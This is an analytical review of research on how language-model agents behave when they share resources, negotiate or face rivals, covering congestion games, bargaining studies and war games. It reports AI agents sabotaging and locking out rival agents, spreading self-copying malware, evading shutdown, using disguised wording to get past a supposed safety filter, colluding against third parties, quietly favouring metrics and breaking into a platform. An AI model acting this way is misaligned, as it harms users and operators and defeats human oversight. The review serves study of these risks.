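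The crossover at half capacity may have a simpler explanation. The table shows how often seven agents making independent random requests would overload the system if they matched their requests to capacity, and how often they would if they requested half the time regardless of capacity.

| Capacity | Ask with probability C/7 | Ask half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
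| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Asking half the time becomes the better policy at a capacity of four, which is also where Johnson's levels 4 and 5 overtook the coin flip. With a capacity of one, level 5 caused overload in 91.5% of rounds, close to the 94% in the table. When capacity was plentiful, level 5 still averaged only about three or four requests, so its low overload rate came partly from leaving capacity unused.

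Johnson also reports that some agents "profit handsomely" while the system fails. With a capacity of one, the level 5 agents that followed their models' predictions won 84% of rounds. But waiting during an overload counts as a win in this study too. Overload occurred in 91.5% of rounds, so an agent could have won by using the resource in at most 8.5% of them, and these agents won mostly by staying away.

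### Watching and talking

Letting agents see more of what others have done can make congestion worse. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, play El Farol and five other games for 20 rounds. By default, each agent saw only a summary of the previous round. The researchers then added links that let agents see particular peers' past choices.

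In the El Farol game, the group's total payoff tended to fall as the number of links rose. Agents avoided what they had seen their peers do, and agents that all react to the same crowd can leave together and then return together. In games where agents benefit from making the same choice, more information usually helped or at least did no harm.

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar that became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. The agents could talk to others nearby. They had no assigned goal and were not told the limit, though those inside were told whether the bar was comfortable.

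In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the limit. When the bar became crowded, the agents inside stayed put in 42% of their moves, down from 77%. One agent stepped outside and told its neighbours that it was making space. These agents moved one step at a time and could react as the bar filled up, which is easier than all having to decide at once whether to send a request.

### Repeated requests

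Unlike an El Farol player, who makes at most one request per round, a program can send thousands. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the agents had no other way to coordinate, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests, about 20,500 for every job the system accepted.

If a free slot goes to whichever request arrives next, an agent can improve its chances by asking more often. This resembles a Tullock contest, in which each contestant's chance of winning depends on its effort relative to the others'. If every agent doubles its rate of requests, each has the same chance as before, but the system receives twice the traffic. Sending a request takes an agent few resources, so agents have little reason to stop.

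Anthropic places more emphasis on the tendency of copies of one model to act alike. In another experiment, it asked each agent in a group to build something impressive. Although the agents could communicate, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Both explanations may apply to the job queue, but agents that are not identical can also race for slots, so using a mixture of models might not end the race. Anthropic gives figures for only one run, which may not be typical.

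The AI crawlers that knocked small code-hosting sites offline were competing with one another, according to Willis and colleagues. Their operators want the data, but an outage mostly harms the sites and their users. An operator that slows its crawler gets its data later, and the site may still go offline if others continue. A crawler can follow fixed rules without using a language model, so these cases are evidence about shared capacity but provide little evidence about how language models choose.

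### Cooperation in repeated resource games

Language models sometimes demand less when they interact repeatedly. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents running on Gemini Pro bid for network capacity in a Tullock contest. Each agent received a share of the capacity equal to its share of the total bids, and paid what it had bid.

When two agents each value the full capacity at 2, each bids 0.5 at equilibrium and nets 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each gets half the capacity and nets 0.9. Over successive ten-round games, the agents lowered their bids and approached the best joint outcome. In one game, an agent that had bid 0.1 against a rival's 0.2 kept its bid low, reasoning that its payoff of 0.57 was still better than 0.5.

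The prompt strongly encouraged this behaviour. It stated that everyone would gain by lowering their bids together, and it instructed agents to signal with a low bid, match a cooperative rival and punish an exploitative one. When the prompt instead instructed agents to maximise only their current-round payoff, they moved to the equilibrium.

Yao and colleagues found similar cooperation in a game of Cournot competition. Two agents cut their output from 5 units each to 3.75 within five rounds, which raises each agent's profit from 25 to about 28. They became more self-interested as the game neared its end and stopped cooperating in the last round. The cooperation in these games could harm others and may amount to collusion, because lower bids reduce the network operator's revenue and lower output raises the price customers pay.

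These results are compatible with the overload experiments. The bidding system divides whatever capacity it has, so high bids waste money but cannot overload it. Cooperation also broke down in larger groups when agents saw only the total of everyone's actions, although that total was enough to calculate their own payoffs. An agent waiting for a busy server often sees even less, perhaps only whether its own request succeeded.

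### "Tribes" and "aggression"

Mori and Johnson used a statistical method to sort their 154 agents into three behavioural types.

| Type | Share of agents | Rounds in which it asked | Rounds in which it asked during overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 27% | 59% | 21% |
| Conservative | 25% | 20% | 18% |
| Opportunistic | 48% | 85% | 74% |

The "Aggressive" agents contributed far less to overload than the "Opportunistic" ones and were the most likely to get capacity when they requested it. Neither type was aggressive in the sense of harming a rival to gain an advantage, since an agent whose request pushed demand above capacity lost a point too.

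Repeated requests could become aggressive if an agent accepted temporary losses to drive its rivals away, as in a war of attrition. One sign would be that it kept requesting capacity during overloads, then requested less once they had withdrawn. High request rates alone do not show this, since an agent may expect demand to be low.

"Tribe" is also a misleading name for these three types, because the agents did not know who else was playing and many of those grouped together came from different runs. The prompts explain much of the grouping. Nearly three-quarters of the agents told to be optimistic or to follow trends ended up in the Opportunistic group.

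The word fits Johnson's level 5 somewhat better, because those agents had groups they could join and leave. But outside code formed the groups, and Johnson leaves open whether agents would form them on their own. Opposing blocs can also arise without social ties. Yeung and Zhang describe a 1999 version of the minority game in which each agent adjusted only how often it repeated the last winning choice. Under most scoring rules, the agents split into one group that nearly always repeated that choice and another that nearly always made the opposite one.

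Calling such behaviour tribal or aggressive could also suggest the wrong remedy. Random delays can spread out requests from agents that happen to act alike, but they will not stop an agent that deliberately shuts out its rivals.

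## Agents with incompatible tasks on one computer system

The coding agents that locked out their rivals were in an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Each run, or episode, involved three copies of the same Claude model. Anthropic asked each copy to migrate a backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, from Python to another programming language. It gave each copy a different target language and did not mention the other two copies.

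Each agent worked on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and the backend was on a fourth machine that all three could change. One agent noted in its reasoning that it had administrator rights and could take away its rivals' rights. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each limited to four hours.

### How the conflict escalated

The agents did not know about one another, so their first sign of a rival was an unexplained change. An agent might deploy a Rust version of the backend and later find a TypeScript version in its place. All the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, although the change could have come from a colleague with different instructions, an automatic process or the agent's own mistake.

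The agents then began to protect their own work and sabotage each other's. They wrote programs that repeatedly stopped their rivals' programs, disguised harmful code as another agent's, and deployed malware that copied itself. In many episodes, one agent eventually removed the others' access to the machine.

The Claude agents in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* were right to suspect interference, because someone was undoing each agent's work, but they were wrong about the reason for it. The word "paranoid" in the title is therefore only half right.

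Agents with no hostile aims can come to treat one another as enemies. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that an attacker, rather than a colleague with a different task, is changing its work. Finding overwritten files hardly changes this estimate, because an attacker and a colleague are about equally likely to overwrite them. The agent then finds a program that keeps stopping its own, and judges this five times as likely to come from an attacker as from a colleague. Its estimate rises to 36%. If it then loses access to an account and applies the same five-to-one ratio, its estimate rises to 74%.

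The factor of five is too high if the agent has been stopping its rivals' programs, because a colleague is then likely to retaliate too. Once the agent allows for its own conduct, the factor falls towards one and its suspicion stays near 10%. Anthropic attributes the behaviour of two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a similar failure. They repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals, and their sabotage was the worst of any model tested.

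Misreading a rival's motives may explain only part of the escalation, because an agent can consider locking out rivals even when it suspects they are colleagues. One agent running on Mythos Preview, a more capable model, described removing its rivals' access as "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable.

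In the episodes that ended well, agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and stopped escalating. This fits the idea that suspicion drove the conflict, but the agents may instead have stopped fighting first, which gave them more opportunity to learn what their rivals wanted. A comparison in which the agents knew one another's tasks from the start would help separate the effect of suspicion from that of the conflicting tasks, but Anthropic reports none.

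### Lockouts, truces and unfinished fights

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to a resolution, such as standing down |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on at the end |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, the highest share of any model, and Sonnet 5 had the second highest. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With 120 episodes per model, the gap between Mythos 5 and these two older models is too large to be due to chance.

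Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours, whereas Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens of episodes unresolved, some of which might have ended with more time. Lockouts also count as settlements, so a fast settlement is not necessarily a good one. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

The 98% figure also does not reflect some of the force that Mythos 5 used. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent ended the conflict with a lockout, then reversed it, and all three later agreed on a truce. Anthropic counted these episodes as truces because it classified them by their final outcome. The figure therefore measures how well Mythos 5 agents ended their conflicts, and it could be the same whether lockouts along the way were rare or common. On a company's live system, even a temporary lockout could interrupt a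 service or delay urgent repairs.

In many truces, agents stopped the sabotage and also left notes for one another in the project's files, apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the clash and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" but that it had behaved badly itself.

The fighting also ended when all but one agent yielded. As in the game of Chicken, the agent that held firm then got what it wanted, whether or not its language was the best choice for the backend.

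How the models worked on a shared project helps explain some of these differences. When Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a game together, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed many code changes, but few reached the finished version. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while also doing a good deal of work on shared files. Keeping to separate files doesn't help when three agents must replace the same backend. This may be why Sonnet 5 reached more truces than Mythos Preview, although Mythos Preview is better at many other tasks.

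### Tournaments to decide who wins

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a tournament. They agreed to compare how well the application performed in each language and to let the winner keep the backend. In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust agent won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript stopped following their users' instructions.

The Rust agent had proposed the contest partly because it expected to win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust, and it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It also thought a measurable test was an honest way to make its case.

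All three agents might accept a tournament because it can give each a better chance than fighting. Suppose that if they keep fighting, each has a 20% chance of completing its migration, and there is a 40% chance that none does. A tournament with equal odds raises each agent's chance to 33%. But if the chosen measure gives the Rust agent a 70% chance and the others 15% each, the other two would do better to keep fighting. The Rust agent gains from a biased measure only if its rivals miss the bias or have little hope of winning by force.

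It is harder to explain why the losers kept their word. By conceding, they gave up any chance of completing their migrations, when more sabotage might still have given them one. Anthropic calls the tournament a commitment device, but it reports no mechanism that forced the losers to comply. An agent that cared only about its own migration would have agreed to the contest and then ignored a defeat. The losers may have valued fairness, their promise or a working backend, or they may have expected to lose any further fight.

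Cooperating through a tournament has a drawback for the users, because the agents make the decision and two of the three users do not get what they asked for. A performance test also ignores a user's reasons for a request, such as choosing TypeScript for the backend because the company's staff know it. People keep the decision if the agents instead stand down under a truce and ask a human. Anthropic presents this as a tension between giving agents autonomy and keeping them corrigible, meaning open to human correction.

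Agents that readily defer to their peers can also cause harm. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's commentary for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. One agent justified continuing the attack by pointing out that its peers were doing it. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more likely to defer to other agents. Anderson argues that it is now important to know how readily agents will abandon their own task for one that a group gives them. Giving up a task ended the conflict over the backend, but a readiness to do so could also help misconduct spread through a group.

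### A turf war outside the experiment

Anthropic says that a behaviour it had seen in real deployment inspired the experiment, but it does not identify the behaviour. A likely candidate appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a safety and capability report published two months earlier. That report also uses the term "turf war".

While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5, Anthropic found conflict among agents that were solving mathematics problems. A faulty set-up sometimes started several of them in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and limits on how often they could send requests. Many of the agents shut down others that were using the same resources. They also tried to avoid being shut down, for example by disguising their programs or launching decoys.

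In this incident, unlike the later experiment, the tasks were compatible. All the agents could have solved their problems if each had had its own directory and enough capacity. An ordinary configuration mistake can therefore be enough to make agents sabotage one another, even without clashing instructions.

Some of the agents also wrongly concluded that an automatic safety filter was reading their reasoning and shutting them down for using certain keywords. They started using disguised vocabulary to evade this supposed safeguard, when other agents were in fact causing the shutdowns. An agent can thus take increasingly drastic defensive measures without suspecting that it has a rival, and it cannot negotiate a truce with rivals it has not identified.

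The incident makes the 98% figure less reassuring, because these agents were also running on Mythos 5. In the experiment, three agents had up to four hours to work out who was changing the backend and why. The mathematics agents were in a more confusing situation, and Anthropic mentions no truce among them.

Such incidents seem to be very rare. Anthropic found only this one, and agents shutting each other down accounted for less than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored. But this percentage is a poor measure of the risk when agents conflict, because most of those outputs presumably came from agents that had no rival on the same system. The rate could rise much higher if companies run more agents on shared systems, even if the agents do not change.

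### How far the results apply elsewhere

All three agents in an episode were copies of one model, which may have affected both the fighting and the truces. Copies tend to interpret an unexplained change the same way and respond with the same defences. They may also agree easily, since a Mythos 5 agent proposing a truce is addressing two others that probably think much as it does. It might have less success with Opus 4.6 agents that continue the sabotage, so the 98% figure applies only to groups made up entirely of Mythos 5 agents.

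The tasks also made some kind of conflict unavoidable, so the experiment shows how agents behave once their principals have given them incompatible instructions, but not how often principals do this. In another project, Anthropic had many Claude agents work in parallel on one codebase. To avoid duplicating work, each agent claimed a task by creating a small file, and if two agents tried to claim the same task, the system made the second choose another.

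This is the "bourgeois" convention from the Hawk–Dove game, in which whoever arrives second gives way. It works well when agents have other tasks to choose from. Each migration agent had only one task, and its user's instruction seemed to put it in charge of the whole backend. Even with a similar file, the two agents that arrived late would have had to abandon their instructions or challenge the first agent's claim.

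The agents' administrator rights made the most extreme outcome, lockouts, possible. With ordinary accounts, the agents could perhaps still have overwritten one another's work, but removing one another's access would have been harder. The number of lockouts therefore depends on the permissions as well as the model. But nobody told the agents to sabotage one another, and they had less harmful options, so the experiment is better evidence of unprompted aggression than the simulated towns in Emergence World.

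Some of the aggression may come from recklessness in completing tasks and have little to do with rivalry. Anthropic reports in its June system card that Mythos 5 occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8. An agent with this tendency might remove a rival's program just as it would bypass a broken security check. Anderson similarly expects overeager agents to turn increasingly subtle mistakes into conflicts, even where people intended them to cooperate. The mathematics incident, which involved a shared directory, fits this description.

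Researchers could test whether rivalry matters by comparing agents that face a rival with agents that face an obstacle that cannot respond. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) contains scenarios of the second kind. In one, a model shares a machine with an ordinary script that uses up computing power. In the harmful outcome, the model shuts the script down and gives the monitoring system a false explanation. In another, the model uses so much of a rate-limited service that an older program cannot use it.

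The competitor in these scenarios is a script, which cannot retaliate, apologise or agree to a truce. The scenarios can therefore show whether a model is willing to attack a competitor, but not escalation between two agents. Neither they nor Anderson's commentary replicates Anthropic's experiment, so the results for each model depend on Anthropic's tests of its own models.

Anthropic's routine safety tests add little further evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, includes a review by Mythos 5, which recommended acknowledging that the automated tests covered few situations with several agents. Anthropic replied that it planned to include such situations in future. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still described this coverage as relatively thin. Neither document lists another turf war among the behaviours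 that internal monitoring found. That is mildly encouraging, but the reason could be that few of the monitored agents had to share a system with a rival.

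## Negotiation, threats and pre-emptive attack

The coding agents in Anthropic's experiment negotiated only after sabotaging one another, but agents that buy, sell or divide resources for their principals usually negotiate from the start. These agents can harm their principals without attacking anyone, because a failed negotiation can leave both principals with nothing.

### Surplus and breakdown

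A reservation price is the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will accept. Suppose one agent sells server time and will accept no less than $60, while another will pay up to $100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. The $40 difference is the surplus, and the price determines how they divide it. At $75, the buyer gains $25 and the seller gains $15. If they fail to agree, they lose the whole $40.

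An agent that demands most of the surplus isn't being aggressive, because it benefits from the better price and not from weakening the other side. But hard bargaining can waste as much as a fight. In the Nash demand game, two players each name the amount they want without knowing the other's demand. If the demands total no more than the surplus, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. The table gives the row player's gain when the surplus is $40 and each player can demand $10, $20 or $30.

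| | Other demands $10 | Other demands $20 | Other demands $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand $10** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Demand $20** | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| **Demand $30** | 30 | 0 | 0 |

An equal split is an equilibrium, and so is a split that gives either player $30 and the other $10. If both players demand $30, each expecting the other to accept $10, both get nothing. In another equilibrium, each player demands $30 two-thirds of the time and $10 otherwise. Both then demand $30 and get nothing in 44% of meetings, and each player averages $10.

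If the players can demand the full $40, both doing so is also an equilibrium. Each gets nothing, but neither can gain by asking for less on its own, because any positive demand still takes the total above $40. Both must lower their demands for each to get something, whereas in Chicken either of two colliding agents can do better by swerving alone.

Agents rarely know each other's reservation prices, which makes some breakdown unavoidable. Suppose a buyer and a seller each have a reservation price that is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Both submit a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price. In the best-known equilibrium, they exaggerate so much that they trade only if the buyer's reservation price is at least $25 above the seller's. They miss 44% of the deals that would benefit both, but these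 are the least valuable deals, so they lose 16% of the total surplus.

In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no trading rule can secure every beneficial deal in such a situation if agents pursue their own interests, can refuse to trade, and receive no subsidy. In the example above, every rule loses at least 16%. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, cite the proof as context for their finding that even the strongest language models miss some deals.

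### Whether tough agents earn more

A tough agent may get more from each deal but close fewer deals. Suppose a soft agent gets half the surplus in every negotiation. An agent that holds out for 60% earns more per negotiation only if it reaches a deal in more than 83% of them.

An early experiment suggested that AI agents can gain in a negotiation by appearing weak. In 2024, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, had language models divide resources, trade goods and haggle over prices. Agents that pretended to be desperate raised their payoffs by 20% against the standard GPT-4. GPT-4 is now very old, and newer models may be less easily swayed.

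For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share of the surplus. According to MIT Sloan's account of the competition, aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal, but they reached an impasse more often.

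The findings on warmth and dominance are compatible, because an agent can be warm in tone and still demand a lot. But they are only correlations, and people who asked their agents to be warm may have written better prompts in other ways. Some entrants relied on neither style and used prompt injection, which is closer to an attack than any demand for a better price because it hides instructions in a message to take control of the agent that reads it.

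Bergemann and colleagues compared models instead of prompts. Five models each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves, in 15,000 negotiations over products from Craigslist and Amazon. The seller posted a price, and the two sides had up to ten rounds to agree. A deal could benefit both sides in two-thirds of the negotiations. For these, the table shows each model's share of the surplus when it closed a deal, and its average share when failed negotiations count as zero.

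| Model | Buyer, per deal | Buyer, per attempt | Seller, per deal | Seller, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 46% | 77% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 43% | 73% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 33% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 32% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 21% | 58% | 55% |

OpenAI's o3 did best on both measures and in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its reservation price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller and closed 96% of its deals. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded more slowly as a seller and closed 92%, the lowest rate of the five, but it still ranked second per attempt because it won a larger share per deal.

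As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other model, but it closed only 86% of its deals and got the smallest share of the surplus.

In both studies, tough agents earned more per completed deal. When failed negotiations are also counted, the Yale results favour an agent that opens high and then concedes, while the MIT results suggest that an agent that stays aggressive loses deals. Neither study proves that toughness caused the higher earnings. The five models also differ in general ability, and the Yale prompt advised all of them to open aggressively.

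Some of o3's success came from pushing its opponents into losses. In a third of the cases, no price could benefit both sides, so the right outcome was no deal. Sellers facing o3 still sold below their reservation price in 5% of these cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% as the seller. Sellers did this at most 0.4% of the time against any other buyer.

A tough negotiating agent may benefit one principal without benefiting all principals if they all use one. When o3 sold to another copy of itself, its share of the surplus fell from an average of 77% to 68%. If every principal switched to a tough agent, buyers and sellers would still have the same surplus to divide, and any additional breakdowns in negotiation would leave everyone worse off.

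People may also have less control than they expect over how hard their agents bargain. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees. When Anthropic reran the market with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

Agents that usually reach agreement can still lose value by holding out, as in a war of attrition. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), pairs of language models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the available surplus. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for simulated rational agents. After losses from delay were included, the language models kept only 66.2% of the surplus, while the rational agents kept 96.4%.

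### Knowing the other side's limits

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models and found that telling agents each other's reservation prices often made matters worse, although this might be expected to help if private information causes breakdowns.

One of their experiments was a double auction in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price at the same time. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest asking price, and so on. A matched pair traded at the midpoint between the two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. All six agents ran on the same model and had instructions to maximise their own gains.

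In one condition, agents knew their own reservation price and how buyers and sellers ranked by reservation price. In another, they also knew everyone's exact reservation price. The table shows how much of the available surplus agents realised across 30 markets.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact reservation prices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
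| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 92% |

The auction still matched the right agents with one another. For Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, the matched pairs could have realised over 99% of the surplus, but many failed to trade because the buyer bid less than the seller asked. With exact information, sellers on every model set prices further above their costs, and buyers on all but one model bid further below what they could pay.

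Full disclosure turns each match into something close to the Nash demand game. A seller that doesn't know the buyer's limit risks losing the sale with every dollar it adds to its price. If it knows the buyer will pay up to $100, it may ask for $95, while the buyer, knowing the seller will accept $60, bids $65. Larger surpluses leave more room for such clashes. In the markets with the widest margins, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades under full disclosure, and the tenth completed the same number.

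Disclosure had a different effect when two agents took turns. In negotiations over one item with a limit of four messages, it raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93% but made the deals much less equal. Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal from 0, when one side takes everything, to 1 for an equal split. GPT-5.1's average score fell from 0.84 (a 70–30 split) to 0.24 (roughly 94–6).

With only two messages, one side made an offer and the other could accept or refuse it. Fully informed GPT-5.1 sellers got 97% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when they responded to one. A responder gains by accepting any final offer that is better than nothing, so a greedy offer still leads to a deal, though an unequal one. In the auction, the two sides name prices without responding to each other, and no deal happens if both are greedy.

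Longer talks often made the split fairer. Under full disclosure, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. But even with six messages, Grok 4.7 sellers got 99% of the surplus when they made the first offer and 17% when they did not.

Knowing the other side's exact values is more useful when good deals are hard to find. Erdogan and colleagues also had pairs of agents trade several kinds of goods. With two kinds, this information lowered GPT-6 Sol's joint gains from 98% to 91% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72% to 86%. With ten kinds, it helped nine of the ten models.

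Full disclosure also caused losses in auctions between different models. Erdogan and colleagues tested six combinations of models, and disclosure lowered the surplus by 5 to 15 percentage points in each. However, the agents could name a price only once, and a market that let them revise their prices might recover many of the missed trades.

Knowing what the other side wants doesn't always help an agent claim more either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents about the other side's preferences in negotiations over several issues. The agents described these preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. Opening offers heavily influenced the final terms, which may be one reason o3's high opening prices worked so well.

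### The incentive to strike first

An agent that walks away from a sale keeps what it had, but if agents can also use force, refusing to fight may not be safe. In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe. For example, an agent that revokes a rival's access to protect its own files gives the rival a reason to revoke its access first. Two agents that both prefer peace may then fight because each fears the other will attack.

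The table gives the row player's payoffs in a game of this kind.

| | Other waits | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 3 | 0 |
| **Attack** | 2 | 1 |

Each player does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual waiting and mutual attack are both equilibria. If the other player attacks with probability p, the expected payoff is 3(1 − p) for waiting and 2 − p for attacking, so waiting is better when p is below 50%.

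The threshold falls if a surprise attack does more damage. If the payoff from being caught waiting is −4 instead of 0, waiting is better only when p, the risk of attack, is below 17%. An agent that puts this risk at 10% would wait, but one that puts it at 36% would strike first. In the earlier example of coding agents, a single hostile-looking program raised the estimate from 10% to 36%.

### Attack-or-wait games

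In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of a language model play a game of up to ten rounds, choosing in each round whether to attack or do nothing. The game ended as soon as anyone attacked. In the basic version, two players did not know how many rounds there would be and could not communicate. Chupilkin changed one feature at a time by adding a third player, revealing the number of rounds or letting the players send public messages. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an attack, with 20 games for each model in each version.

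| Model | Basic version | Three players | Known length | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| **All models** | **65%** | **81%** | **100%** | **43%** |

Chupilkin calls the game a security dilemma, but the prompt ranked the outcomes as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with attacking a peaceful player as the best outcome. An attack could therefore reflect greed as well as fear.

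Most of the attacks were pre-emptive rather than escalatory. Of the 231 games that ended in an attack, 203 ended in the first round, before any player had seen what another would do. When no model attacked in the first round, the game usually stayed peaceful.

#### More players

Part of the increase with three players comes from having one more player that might attack. If each player had attacked as often as in the basic version and decided independently, 71% of the three-player games would have ended in an attack, but 81% did. The change was clearest for Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic version but attacked in 6 of 20 games with three players.

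#### A known end

When the players knew there would be ten rounds, every game ended in an attack, usually in the first round. Models often justified this by backward induction. An attack is advantageous in the last round because there are no later rounds, so there is no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first.

This argument holds for an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but here an attack also ends the game, so the players lose any later gains from peace. Suppose each player earns 3 for a peaceful round, 4 for attacking alone and 1 for a mutual attack, and payoffs add up over the rounds. Two players that wait for nine rounds and both attack in the tenth earn 28 each, and neither can gain by attacking sooner. A player that attacks in the first round earns at most 4.

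The models' argument holds if only the final outcome counts. The prompt in Chupilkin's annex does not specify whether payoffs accumulate, and the models seem to have interpreted it differently. Claude Sonnet described peace as an "ongoing stream" of good outcomes, while GPT-5 focused on avoiding the worst one. Some of the large gap between these models may therefore come from how they interpreted the rules rather than how aggressive they are.

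#### Messages

Chupilkin attributes the models attacking less often when they could exchange messages to signalling and trust. This is doubtful because players could read each other's messages only after choosing their moves for the round. First-round attacks fell from 51 in 80 games to 33, before any player had read a message. The prospect of communicating, or the extra wording in the prompt, must have made the models more willing to wait.

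Messages may have helped to preserve peace in later rounds, although nothing enforced the promises made in them. One GPT-5 agent proposed that any player wanting to end the peace should announce it a round in advance, which would remove the fear of a surprise attack.

The effect of messages also depends on the game. A promise of peace can make waiting safer in a security dilemma, but messages made crashes more common in Cobben and colleagues' Chicken scenarios.

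### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, describes 21 longer games in which language models led two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each model announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the percentage of games in which each model reached three levels of escalation.

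| Model | Tactical nuclear strikes | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates how often models chose all-out war, because the simulation had a small chance of replacing a model's action with a more drastic one. The opponent could not tell that this was an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way, although it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini started one deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

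No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may make it hard for models to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. In the Chicken scenarios, however, models usually recommended yielding.

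Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. The models used their announcements to deceive. Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, which built trust. Once the conflict reached the nuclear level, its actions were usually more aggressive than it had announced.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Deadlines also raised its win rate from 0% to 75%. In one game against Gemini, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the final turn, when Gemini expected only conventional forces. A player about to lose has little reason to protect a future relationship, much as in the last round of Chupilkin's game.

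### How far the scenarios invite escalation

Models might escalate in these games because the wording and scoring encourage it. Payne's scenarios all began in a crisis, and one of the two countries had risk-tolerant leaders. In some scenarios, backing down could lead allies to defect. Every game had a winner, even those that reached all-out nuclear war, so no result counted as a disaster for both sides. A player that ignores such a disaster will accept much greater risks, as in brinkmanship.

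Payne varied the stakes across seven scenarios, and no model made a concession in any of them. This makes it less likely that one badly worded scenario explains the result. But the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of time pressure from those of the story. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

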